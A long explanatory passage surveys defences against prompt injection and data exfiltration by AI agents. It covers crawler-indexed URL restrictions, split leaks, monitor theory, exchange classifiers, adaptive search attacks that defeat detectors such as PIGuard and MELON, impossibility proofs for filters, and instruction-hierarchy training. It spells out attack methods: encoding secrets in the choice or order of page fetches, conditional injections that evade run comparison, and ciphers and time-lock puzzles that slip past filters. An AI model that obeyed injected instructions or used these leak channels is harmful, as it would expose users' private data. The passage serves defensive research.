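OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a different restriction, under which an agent can fetch an address automatically only if an independent web crawler has already recorded it. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has recorded is unlikely to contain a particular user's data. If the crawler has not recorded an address, the agent has to try another site or the user has to approve the request after seeing a warning. OpenAI preferred this to a list of trusted sites because a trusted site can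 redirect a request elsewhere and a strict list produces frequent warnings that people learn to click through.

The index stops an agent from composing a new address around a secret, but the agent can still leak the secret through its choice of indexed addresses. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that many blogs already have 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit, and that an attacker could prepare thousands. With 1,000 indexed pages, two automatic fetches would carry the security code. The post adds that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges the method.

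OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a safeguard called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when information learned in the conversation would go to a third party. That is the right aim, but an indexed URL has the same text whether the agent chose it for the page's content or to signal a digit of that information.

### Splitting a secret in a controlled test

Attacks on products show that a split leak can work, but give little idea of how often a model carries one out correctly. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. The user asked the model to summarise a web page while a secret sat in its prompt. The page contained injected instructions to send the secret to the attacker, in one request in half of the 480 runs and in four pieces over four requests in the other half.

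Splitting made the attack less reliable. Averaged over the reported configurations, at least one request reached the attacker in 99% of single-request runs and 77% of split runs. The model had to keep track of which piece came next, and each additional call was another chance to fail. In 95% of all successful attacks, the model's final answer was harmless.

The researchers also report that the share of runs with sensitive data in the first request fell from 97% to 26%, which they treat as a gain in stealth. This figure is hard to interpret because they count any fragment of the secret as sensitive data, so most split runs that reached the attacker should have counted too. The share for the first three requests is only 16%, even though those three include the first. The scoring may have missed many fragments. The researchers also don't report the share of split runs in which all four pieces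 arrived, so it is unclear how often the attacker would have obtained the whole secret.

Lan and colleagues state in their abstract that splitting private data across requests gets past simple data loss prevention, which is software that scans outgoing traffic for such data. However, they tested their defences only against single requests. Judging by their rules, two of the filters would miss the four-character pieces in the paper's example. One blocked addresses containing words such as "secret" or "token", and the pieces contain none of these. The other blocked values longer than ten characters whose entropy, a measure of randomness, exceeded 4 bits per character. A four-character piece is too short for this rule to apply, and its entropy cannot exceed 2 bits per character.

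A list of approved destinations blocked every attempt made in a single request. It would have blocked the split attempts too, because all four pieces go to the same unapproved server.

### What a monitor of one run can enforce

Computer security theory gives a precise account of the limits of step-by-step checks. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers any mechanism, such as a firewall or reference monitor, that watches a program run and stops it when the next step would break a policy. Schneider describes each mechanism as an automaton, or state machine. At each step, the automaton either changes state and allows the step or, if no rule applies, stops the program.

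In these terms, a filter without memory is an automaton with a single state. Schneider's example has two states and enforces the policy that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state that allows sending and, once the program reads a file, moves permanently to one that doesn't. No single-state filter can enforce this policy, because it would have to treat every send the same way.

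Schneider then asks which policies such monitors can enforce when they have as many states as they like. Let Π be the set of all runs that a system can produce. A policy is any condition on Π, but a monitor watches one run at a time, so it can enforce only conditions of this form, where *p* is a test on a single run:

P(Π): for every run σ in Π, *p*(σ) is true

An enforceable policy must meet two further requirements. Once a run has failed the test, no later step can make it acceptable, because the monitor has to decide without seeing later steps. Every unacceptable run must also fail after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would have no point at which to stop it. Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. For example, "no customer is charged twice" is a safety property, but "every customer who pays is eventually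 served" is not, because the service could always come later.

The most important policy here is that the secret does not influence what outsiders can observe. Suppose one agent has obeyed the attacker and opens the pages that match the digits of a secret code. Another agent opens pages 4, 8, 2, 9, 1 and 3 every morning because its user wants those six articles. On a day when the code is 482913, both agents make the same requests in the same order, but the attacker learns the code only from the first agent because only its requests depend on the code. If the code had been 115507, the first agent would have opened different pages and the second would have opened the same ones.

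The policy therefore has to compare runs with each other:

For all σ and σ′ in Π: if σ and σ′ differ only in the secret, their outgoing requests are the same

Computer scientists call this noninterference. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the requests would need to have the same probabilities in both cases instead of being identical.

Schneider argues that no test on single runs can express such a policy. If a policy tests each run separately, a set of runs that satisfies it will still satisfy it after some runs are deleted. In the set of all conceivable runs, every code occurs with every sequence of requests. The requests reveal nothing about the code, so this set satisfies the policy. But if we delete every run except those where the requests spell out the code, the remaining set violates the policy.

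A monitor that judges single runs can therefore prevent every leak only by enforcing a stricter policy that also blocks some harmless runs. One such policy is "no sending after reading a file." For the mailbox, this would mean no web fetches after the assistant has read any mail. That stops the attacker, but it also stops the agent that fetches six articles and an assistant whose user wants the opening hours of a restaurant mentioned in an email. Better engineering can reduce these false alarms, but it cannot eliminate them without letting some leaks through.

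Schneider also warns that the rule works only if "sending" covers every way a message can leave, including ways buried deep in the system. For an assistant, sending includes loading an image and opening a link.

A rule that takes earlier steps into account can also leave a gap if it forbids only one order of events. Radware found that OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from using its memory feature in a chat where it had already used a connected service such as Gmail, but ChatGPT could still use its memory first and the connected service afterwards. The researchers used a shared file to plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory, telling it to open a particular email before every reply and do what the email said.

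Schneider assumes that a monitor can stop every action it observes. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) drops this assumption and separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. In SearchLeak, for example, Copilot's safeguard could not prevent the browser's image request. Schneider's result does not cover mechanisms that analyse a program before it runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of analysis to check an agent's whole plan against rules about the order of its steps.

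### Counters and budgets

The simplest form of memory is a counter. If the assistant may make only three fetches in a session, an attacker with ten pages can learn three of the six digits, which leaves 1,000 possible codes instead of a million. A login page that locks after a few wrong guesses would probably still keep the attacker out. But an attacker with 1,000 pages can learn all six digits in two fetches, which the counter allows, so the choice of addresses has to be limited too.

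A designer could combine the two in a budget. Each fetch would count as log₂ *N* bits, where *N* is the number of addresses the agent could have chosen, and the monitor would refuse any fetch that took the total above a limit. If an agent researching a topic picks each page from about 50 links, each choice counts as 5.6 bits, so a budget of 19.9 bits would stop it after its third page. Thirty pages would take about 169 bits, enough for eight security codes. Honest browsing leaves almost all of this capacity unused, but the budget has to count it because the monitor cannot detect which choices depended on a secret.

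The monitor would also have trouble determining *N*, because an agent that may open any indexed address has a very large number of options, and the monitor lacks information about which ones belong to the attacker.

Embrace The Red suggests a less demanding measure, which is to stop an agent from opening the same address twice in a session or to answer the second request from a stored copy. This would disrupt the simplest leak, in which the agent opens page 4 every time the digit 4 occurs, but Radware's separate addresses for each position already avoid repetition. Ten pages can also be visited once each in 3,628,800 different orders, which is more than the million possible codes, although a model might make mistakes in translating a code into an order. If the order is lost as well, twenty pages are enough, since the agent can visit or skip each one, giving 2²⁰, or just over a million, combinations.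 Embrace The Red expects some leakage to remain.

It is also hard to decide when the counter should reset. The instruction that Radware planted in ChatGPT's memory took effect in every new chat, so if the counter reset with each chat, an attacker could take one letter per conversation. A security code would expire before the attacker had all of it, but an address or a medical diagnosis would not. A counter that never reset would cover this case, but it would eventually block any site the user visits regularly.

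A monitor that waits for a suspicious pattern may also have to let several requests through before the pattern appears, and by the sixth request the attacker has the code. Holding the requests back until the monitor has seen enough of them usually doesn't work, because an agent needs to read one page before it can decide what to do next. The monitor therefore has to act on partial evidence, and the earlier it acts, the more legitimate tasks it interrupts.

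Lan and colleagues recommend both limits per session and comparison across requests to find split leaks. They did not test either one.

### Reviewing the whole exchange

A reviewer that reads the entire conversation has more information than a counter. In the mailbox example, it would see the attacker's email, with its instruction to open one page per digit, and the six fetches that followed. It still cannot observe what the agent would have done with a different code, but it could make a well-supported guess from the email.

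Anthropic has tested this kind of review on the related problem of jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get the model to give forbidden information in its answer, such as help with chemical weapons. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are models trained to stop these attacks. In the earlier version, one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the answer without seeing the prompt.

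Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two ways past classifiers that examine only one side of a conversation. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question across a long text, for example as functions in a body of code, and ask the model to put it together. Or the attacker could agree on a private vocabulary with the model, so that an answer about "food flavorings" was really about chemical reagents. In both cases, neither side of the conversation was recognisably harmful on its own.

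The replacement, called an exchange classifier, reads the prompt together with the answer as the model writes it. The researchers paid people to look for jailbreaks and counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The old system had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, less than half the rate.

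With so few cases, chance could explain much of the difference. If both systems had been equally weak, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time, assuming the queries were independent. The systems also differed in more than context, since the exchange classifier was a larger model than the old answer classifier and the two protected different versions of Claude. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the protected model matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. Attackers also needed more time against the new system. Four attacks on the old system got answers to all eight questions and took 27 hours each on average, while the only such attack on the new one took 100 hours.

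Reading the whole exchange with a larger model took about 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers. To reduce this, the researchers added a smaller classifier that read every exchange first and passed about a tenth of them to the larger, more accurate one. The smaller classifier could raise many false alarms without blocking users because it only referred exchanges onward. Together with newer models and other optimisations, this cut the system's computation by a factor of 5.4, while the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities stayed about the same.

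Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version, whose first check reuses the protected model's internal activations, increases computation by about 1%. In a month of traffic, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries, compared with 0.38% for the original system. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

A false-alarm rate of 0.05% is one in 2,000 exchanges, which few people chatting with an assistant would notice. But an agent may take hundreds of steps for one request. If a reviewer independently raised a false alarm at 0.05% of steps, it would interrupt about 10% of 200-step tasks. The actual figure could be higher or lower, because Anthropic measured the 0.05% rate on conversations and because the steps of one task resemble each other.

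Split leaks also differ from jailbreaks in where the evidence is. A harmful answer has to contain the harmful information in some form, so a classifier that knows the private vocabulary can recognise it. The six page requests are harmless in themselves, so the reviewer has to find the evidence in the attacker's email and its connection to the requests.

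## Filters that are themselves language models or classifiers

Many filters for injected instructions are trained models, as is the exchange classifier that protects Claude. Such a filter can catch wordings its developers never collected, but it will also miss some attacks, and an attacker who can test texts against it can search for the ones that get through.

### How a classifier filter works

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested four filters of this kind: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Model Armor is proprietary, but the developers of the other three all started from BERT, a small language model, and trained it further on ordinary prompts and known attacks until it could tell them apart.

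A classifier gives each new text a confidence score, and the software blocks the text if the score passes a threshold. The software can score incoming mail, the agent's messages or its tool calls this way. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more genuine mail.

Blocking a whole message also deprives the user of its harmless parts. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to delete the injected instruction and pass on the rest. The filter should not delete every command, because ordinary mail contains many harmless ones, and one message in AgentDojo is a to-do list. It therefore receives the user's request along with the data and uses it to identify commands that are out of place. It was trained on pairs of raw and cleaned text. On average across several benchmarks, the filter reduced attack success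 from over 40% to about 2% and utility by about 1%.

Those attacks all came from fixed templates. Wang and colleagues left out attacks that use optimisation and expect that the most sophisticated ones could defeat DataFilter.

### Searching for text that passes both

Let *F*(*x*) be the filter's score for a text *x*, and τ the threshold. To get past the filter and hijack the agent, the attacker needs a text that meets two conditions:

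*F*(*x*) < τ, and the agent carries out the attacker's task after reading *x*

These conditions would conflict if the wording that persuades the agent also triggered the filter. In the known attacks it often does, because the attacker tells the model outright to ignore its previous instructions. But an agent can be persuaded without that phrase. One text that got past Protect AI's detector was a short note that presented deleting a file as company procedure for rescheduling a meeting. Out of context, nothing about such a note is malicious, and a filter strict enough to block it would also block many genuine notes.

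Nasr and colleagues describe the search for these texts as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidates, scores them, selects the most promising and updates the method for producing the next batch. The score matters most, because if the attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded, a near miss looks the same as a hopeless text and the search is little better than guessing. With a graded score, the attacker can keep and build on a rewording that the filter rates as slightly less suspicious.

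The same weakness appeared earlier in image recognition, where attackers altered a picture so that it fooled both a classifier and the detector meant to protect it.

### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers ran the loop in four ways:

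- The gradient method uses a model's internal values to work out which word replacements would bring its output closer to the attacker's goal. The researchers tried it on only one defence, because they consider such methods unreliable for language models.
- In reinforcement learning, a second language model writes the attacks and receives a reward for each one according to its score. It gets five tries per session, and training then adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring attacks become more likely.
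- The search method keeps a pool of attack texts and asks a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rewrite the better ones. Another model rates each result from 1 to 10. The search can query the defended agent up to 800 times.
- Over 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They typed injected instructions by hand and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded.

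The researchers ran the search on 80 AgentDojo cases from the workspace, Slack and travel settings. They also gave the search the detector's verdict and confidence score. The table shows the results for agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column includes only cases where the search succeeded.

| Defence | Clean utility | Success of a static attack | Success of the search | Median queries to the first success |
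|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard was the only detector to stop the static attack completely, but it roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. PromptGuard barely affected the agent's ordinary work but stopped very little. In every row, the attacker needed at most a few dozen more queries.

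The results also depended on the model behind the filter. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 49% of cases against PIGuard and 81% against Protect AI. Without any defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack, but the search still succeeded in 75% of cases. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these figures.

The other eight defences fared no better:

- Three change the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting marks part of it with special tokens, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The search succeeded more than 95% of the time against each on Gemini 2.5 Pro. RPO, which adds an optimised warning against jailbreaks, fell to reinforcement learning 98% of the time and to the gradient method 96%.
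- Three train the model itself. StruQ failed in every case the researchers tried, mostly because the attacks imitated system-level instructions. MetaSecAlign had reported 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, and the search reached 96%. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, fell every time.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know.

Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the software flags the text because it has probably diverted the model. Researchers trained an attack that did not interfere with the secret word but redefined the task. The detector did not flag the text, and the main model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

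### Comparing two runs of the agent

MELON checks actions instead of wording. It runs the agent normally and records the tool calls, then runs it again with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the second run makes one of the same tool calls, MELON attributes that call to an instruction in the data, because the user's request was absent from that run.

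This test works well as long as the injected instruction acts the same way in both runs. The attacker can write an instruction that applies only during the user's real task and tells the agent to do nothing unusual if it is only summarising. The tool call then appears only in the first run. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search reached 76% without any information about MELON, because some of its texts happened to behave this way. When given MELON's paper and code, it quickly found the conditional approach and reached 95%.

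*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) removes this opening by keeping the user's request and the agent's history the same in both runs it compares. In the second run, it rewrites the outside text to weaken anything that sounds like a command. If the agent still tries to make the tool call, the user's request probably explains it. Because both runs have the same task, the attacker can no longer use the task to tell them apart. In the researchers' own test, with an attack adapted from Nasr and colleagues, 6.6% of attacks succeeded on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for the defences that had done well in static tests. He and colleagues do not claim a proof, and AttriGuard roughly doubles the number of tokens the agent uses.

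### Adding more filters

If two filters each missed 10% of attacks and their misses were unrelated, only 1% of attacks would pass both. That figure applies to attacks written without regard to the filters, but an attacker can search for texts that pass both. Filters trained on similar collections of known attacks are also likely to miss similar texts, which would raise the share that passes both above 1%.

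Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still succeeded when they combined several guardrails, though they give no figures for detectors in sequence. They did test detectors alongside MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection. Their search attack succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign alone, 95% with PromptGuard added, 94% with Protect AI, 82% with Model Armor and 64% with PIGuard. Adding PIGuard raised the median number of queries from 37 to 93. With PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was 46. The median for the two layers together is therefore closer to the sum of their separate medians than to the product, as one would expect if feedback lets the attacker work on both layers at once.

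### How far these results carry over

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the twelve defences on AgentDojo, RPO and Circuit Breakers on a jailbreak benchmark called HarmBench, and StruQ and Data Sentinel on separate benchmarks. For each defence, they also picked the attack they thought most likely to work. The rates are therefore not a ranking of the defences, and the researchers warn against reading them as one.

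The attacker in these tests also had advantages that a real one may lack. A stranger emailing an office assistant doesn't see the filter's confidence score or a transcript of the agent's reasoning. He et al. consider an attacker with full information unlikely in practice and use one as a stress test. But an attacker doesn't always need information from the victim's account, because anyone can subscribe to a commercial assistant and practise on it, or run an openly published detector on their own computer. A text that works there may not work on the victim's mailbox, where the user's request is different, so the published rates probably overstate the danger of a single email.

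In 29 cases that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The human result combines the efforts of hundreds of people, and the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. Success per submission was often low. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, for example, MELON reduced it from 11.1% to 0.4%. MELON made the attack much harder for the average participant, though not for the most successful ones.

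### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who cannot search can still try again. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are lower than this formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are harder to break than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes the figures to a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Narisetty and colleagues attribute them to coding tests, which seems to be a mistake, because Anthropic's system card (its published report of a model's test results) lists Gray Swan's tool-use benchmark separately from coding. For a later model, VentureBeat reports that Anthropic gave results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts for Gray Swan's benchmark and at 1 and 200 for coding.

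| Attempts | Reported success | If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance | If 63% of scenarios had a 7.5% chance and the rest none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

To test that explanation, suppose that a share *f* of scenarios can be broken, that each attempt on one of these succeeds with probability *q*, and that the rest never break. The chance of success within *k* attempts is then *f* × (1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ). The last column shows the results for *f* = 63% and *q* = 7.5%, which are within half a percentage point of all three reported figures.

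Three figures are not enough to prove that the scenarios divide this way. Some of the resistant ones may have a small chance of breaking that would show up after a thousand attempts. But the calculation shows how an average can mislead an operator. The 63% is an average over all the scenarios and may not describe any individual agent. At least one of a hundred attempts will almost always succeed against an agent that resembles the breakable scenarios, but rarely against one that resembles the others.

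Newer models do much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results from a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, where the instruction arrives through data, not from the user. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Within fifteen attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time on Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts on Opus 5 were independent, a 0.2% success rate would give about 3% after fifteen, more than the observed 2.0%, so here too some scenarios appear to be harder than others.

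These figures are not comparable with those for Opus 4.5. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news site, the new benchmark replaced the older one because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score on the older one. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and Anthropic helped develop it with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI safety and standards. A set of prepared attacks is a weaker test than a search that revises its attacks based on how the model responds.

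Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%.

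OpenAI's tests found a similar difference between sources of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives attack success rates against GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% when the user typed the attack and 3.77% when the agent found it in outside content. The second rate is the relevant one for an agent that reads mail.

### Proofs that some filtering is impossible

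Better training keeps lowering these rates, but two theoretical papers identify conditions under which no filter can work. Both concern users who try to extract harmful content, but their arguments also apply to an attacker who has taken control of an agent.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem states that no general procedure can decide, for any given program, whether its behaviour has a certain property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A filter that must recognise every harmful program would need such a procedure. The paper acknowledges that the theorem strictly applies only to machines with unlimited memory.

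Their main result assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its output, such as a code or cipher, and that the filter has no information about which transformations the recipient can undo. It also assumes that a forbidden message remains forbidden in any form the recipient can turn back into the original. The result does not require unlimited memory.

The mailbox example illustrates the proof. The attacker's email gives the agent a secret six-digit key and tells it to add the key to the security code and keep only the last six digits of the sum. With the code 482913 and the key 250000, the agent sends 732913. The right key can turn the code into any six-digit number, so a filter that reads only the outgoing number would have to block all six-digit numbers to block the code in every recoverable form.

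The general proof is the same. Suppose a filter permits one output and forbids another. Some reversible transformation turns the forbidden output into the permitted one, so the permitted output might be a disguised version of the forbidden one, and the filter should have blocked it. A consistent filter must therefore permit everything or nothing.

Glukhov and colleagues point out that this result applies only to filters that judge each output alone. In the example, the key is in the attacker's email, so a filter that also reads the email could recover the code. The theorem also does not establish how often real models carry out such transformations correctly, or how often a filter would fail against attackers who do not use them.

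Even a stricter rule that permits only outputs from a short approved list can let a secret leak. The researchers show that two approved outputs are enough to leak it one bit at a time over many requests, as in the leak that used ten web pages. They conclude that developers should treat filtering as a security problem and rely on measures such as access control.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter that reads the input and takes less computing time than the model it protects. They use a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to create but slow to solve. Take *n* to be the product of two large prime numbers, and compute

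*r*^(2ᵗ) mod *n*

by squaring *r* a total of *t* times and keeping the remainder after division by *n* each time. Nobody has found a shortcut that works without the two primes, and extra computers do not help because each squaring needs the previous result. A person who has the primes can reduce the exponent first. With the tiny primes 3 and 11, *n* is 33, and the exponent can be reduced modulo (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. For *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 shrinks to 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Ten squarings give the same answer, but with a large *t* they take far longer than the shortcut.

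The proof describes an attacker and a specially built model:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful prompt, using the solution to the puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted prompt together look like random bits.
2. A simple text generator normally chooses its words with random bits. The attacker supplies these bits instead and gets an innocent-looking text.
3. The model works backwards from the text to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the prompt and obeys it.

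A filter that has too little time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish this text from any other that the generator produces, so it cannot block this text without also blocking harmless ones. Ball and colleagues also prove versions of this result in which the filter is more powerful and the model shares a key with the attacker, and one in which the filter may edit the prompt.

Their theorem shows that a model exists for which no fast input filter works, but not that this is true of every model. The model in the proof searches its input for hidden puzzles, a construction the researchers themselves call contrived. They argue more generally that filtering without access to a model's internals is impossible in principle, but the proof doesn't establish this. The more ordinary danger is that a large model can decode something that a small filter cannot. Nasr and colleagues tried encodings and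 other languages in their search, but many of the successful texts they published are plain office prose that a filter can read.

In their theorem on output filters, Ball and colleagues assume that the harm in an answer is hard to detect, as in a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. They say that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. It is easy to check whether a web fetch goes to a server on an approved list, so the theorem does not rule out a filter that checks destinations.

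### Cheap protection against ordinary attacks

Most people who plant instructions in web pages and emails probably will not run 800 queries against a copy of the target. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are easy to deploy and can stop some unsophisticated attacks, and recommend using them as one limited part of a defence. DataFilter's results give a reasonable idea of what a good filter can do against familiar attacks. But buyers cannot assume that every product does as well, because Model Armor and PromptGuard hardly reduced the success of AgentDojo's static attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

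Additional safeguards can also help against a more persistent attacker. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. For Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic produced these figures using its own attacker, but they show that adding a safeguard can make little difference if the safeguard is weak.

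A filter can also warn the operator of an attack. Attackers allowed ten attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded only about half as often as those allowed a hundred, so an operator who blocks a sender after a few flagged messages can reduce a simple attacker's chance of success. A more careful attacker can use a new address each time, or practise elsewhere and send only the message that works.

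## Teaching the model to tell instructions from data

A filter doesn't make the agent's model less likely to follow injected instructions. Developers have also tried to change the model so that it treats a command in an email as text to process, not an instruction to follow. Most of these methods train the model on examples of conflicting instructions, and a few change the network's architecture.

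### Ranking messages by authority

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model should rank system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results. A lower-ranked instruction can still be legitimate. If a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars, it should accept a user's request to speak Spanish but ignore an order to sell a car for one dollar.

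The OpenAI researchers generated training examples of legitimate and illegitimate instructions. For legitimate ones, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request. For illegitimate ones, they trained it to answer as if it had never read the lower-ranked text. They treated every instruction on a web page as illegitimate and used a second model to write injections for the training pages.

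The training raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training. Describing the ranking in the prompt instead worked much less well. The trained model also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks, and the researchers expected powerful attacks to still succeed.

OpenAI has since added a developer rank between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let *C*ᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of rank *i*, counting down from the highest, and let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses. Then

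*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if some response belongs to both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise

The model therefore follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one. Taken literally, this rule does not stop the attack in the mailbox example. The user asks for a summary, the attacker's email contains an instruction to make a web fetch that includes the security code, and the model can do both. Preventing the fetch requires either a higher-ranked message that forbids acting on instructions in mail or training the model to treat all such instructions as illegitimate, as Wallace and colleagues did. An agent trained this way would also ignore a to-do list that its user had asked it to work through.

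### Training against a live attacker

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning on deliberately easy tasks, such as including the word "kiwi" or keeping a PIN secret, so that a short program could check each response and failures would mostly reflect the conflict between instructions. A second model, without safety guardrails, wrote the conflicting message. It tested each draft on the current GPT-5-Mini and revised it within a fixed number of tries, so the attacks became harder as GPT-5-Mini improved. Some tasks penalised refusal, for example when the developer had stated that a password was not confidential.

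| Test (higher is better) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 robustness tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Human attackers who adapted to the model | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Conflicts between system and user | 84% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's older o1 model | 71% | 66% |

The gain against human attackers is the most informative, because they could respond to what the model did. These attackers still defeated the trained model 11.8% of the time. The model reached the top of OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection against agents, but that test used static attacks. In OpenAI's tests, some injections also succeeded against its newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

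*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a few role labels, fixed at training time, are too coarse for agents. An agent may load instruction files from both its own developer and strangers, and the labels do not distinguish them. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on five ranks of instructions and penalises violations of the top ranks more heavily, but an agent can receive instructions from more than five sources.

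*IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that IHEval, an established test of whether models follow these rankings, gives the model ready-made tool calls and results, so it does not measure what happens when an agent chooses its own calls. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites earlier work in which models responded more to social signs of authority than to the intended ranking. An attacker could exploit this by posing as the head of a company's security team.

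### Separate channels for instructions and data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) is based on the parameterised query. An application passes the instruction and the data to StruQ separately, and StruQ joins them with reserved markers. It first deletes any copies of the markers from the data, repeating until none remain, because deleting one marker can bring together the two halves of another.

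The model also has to learn what the markers mean. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, two small open models, on a standard collection of instructions and answers. They left half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, if an example included data, they inserted an instruction from a different example into that data, sometimes after a fake answer that made the original task look finished. The correct answer was always the one to the original instruction.

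In the tests, the attacker tried to make the model print a particular word. The best handwritten attack succeeded 96% of the time on the undefended models, and no handwritten attack exceeded 2% on the trained ones. A gradient attack still succeeded 58% of the time on the trained Llama model, down from 97% on the undefended one.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, trace this weakness to the training objective. Let *x* be a prompt containing an injection, *y*⁺ the answer to the user and *y*⁻ the answer to the attacker. StruQ's training minimises −log *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*), which makes the right answer more likely. But a model with a vocabulary of *V* tokens has *V*ᴸ possible answers of length *L*, so making one of them more likely has little effect on most of the others, including *y*⁻. SecAlign therefore trains on both answers and minimises

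−log σ( β log [π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)] )

Here π is an answer's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the model before this training, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the right answer becomes more likely than it was at the start, or when the attacker's answer becomes less likely. On Llama-7B, the average log probability of the attacker's answer fell to about −140 with StruQ and −300 with SecAlign.

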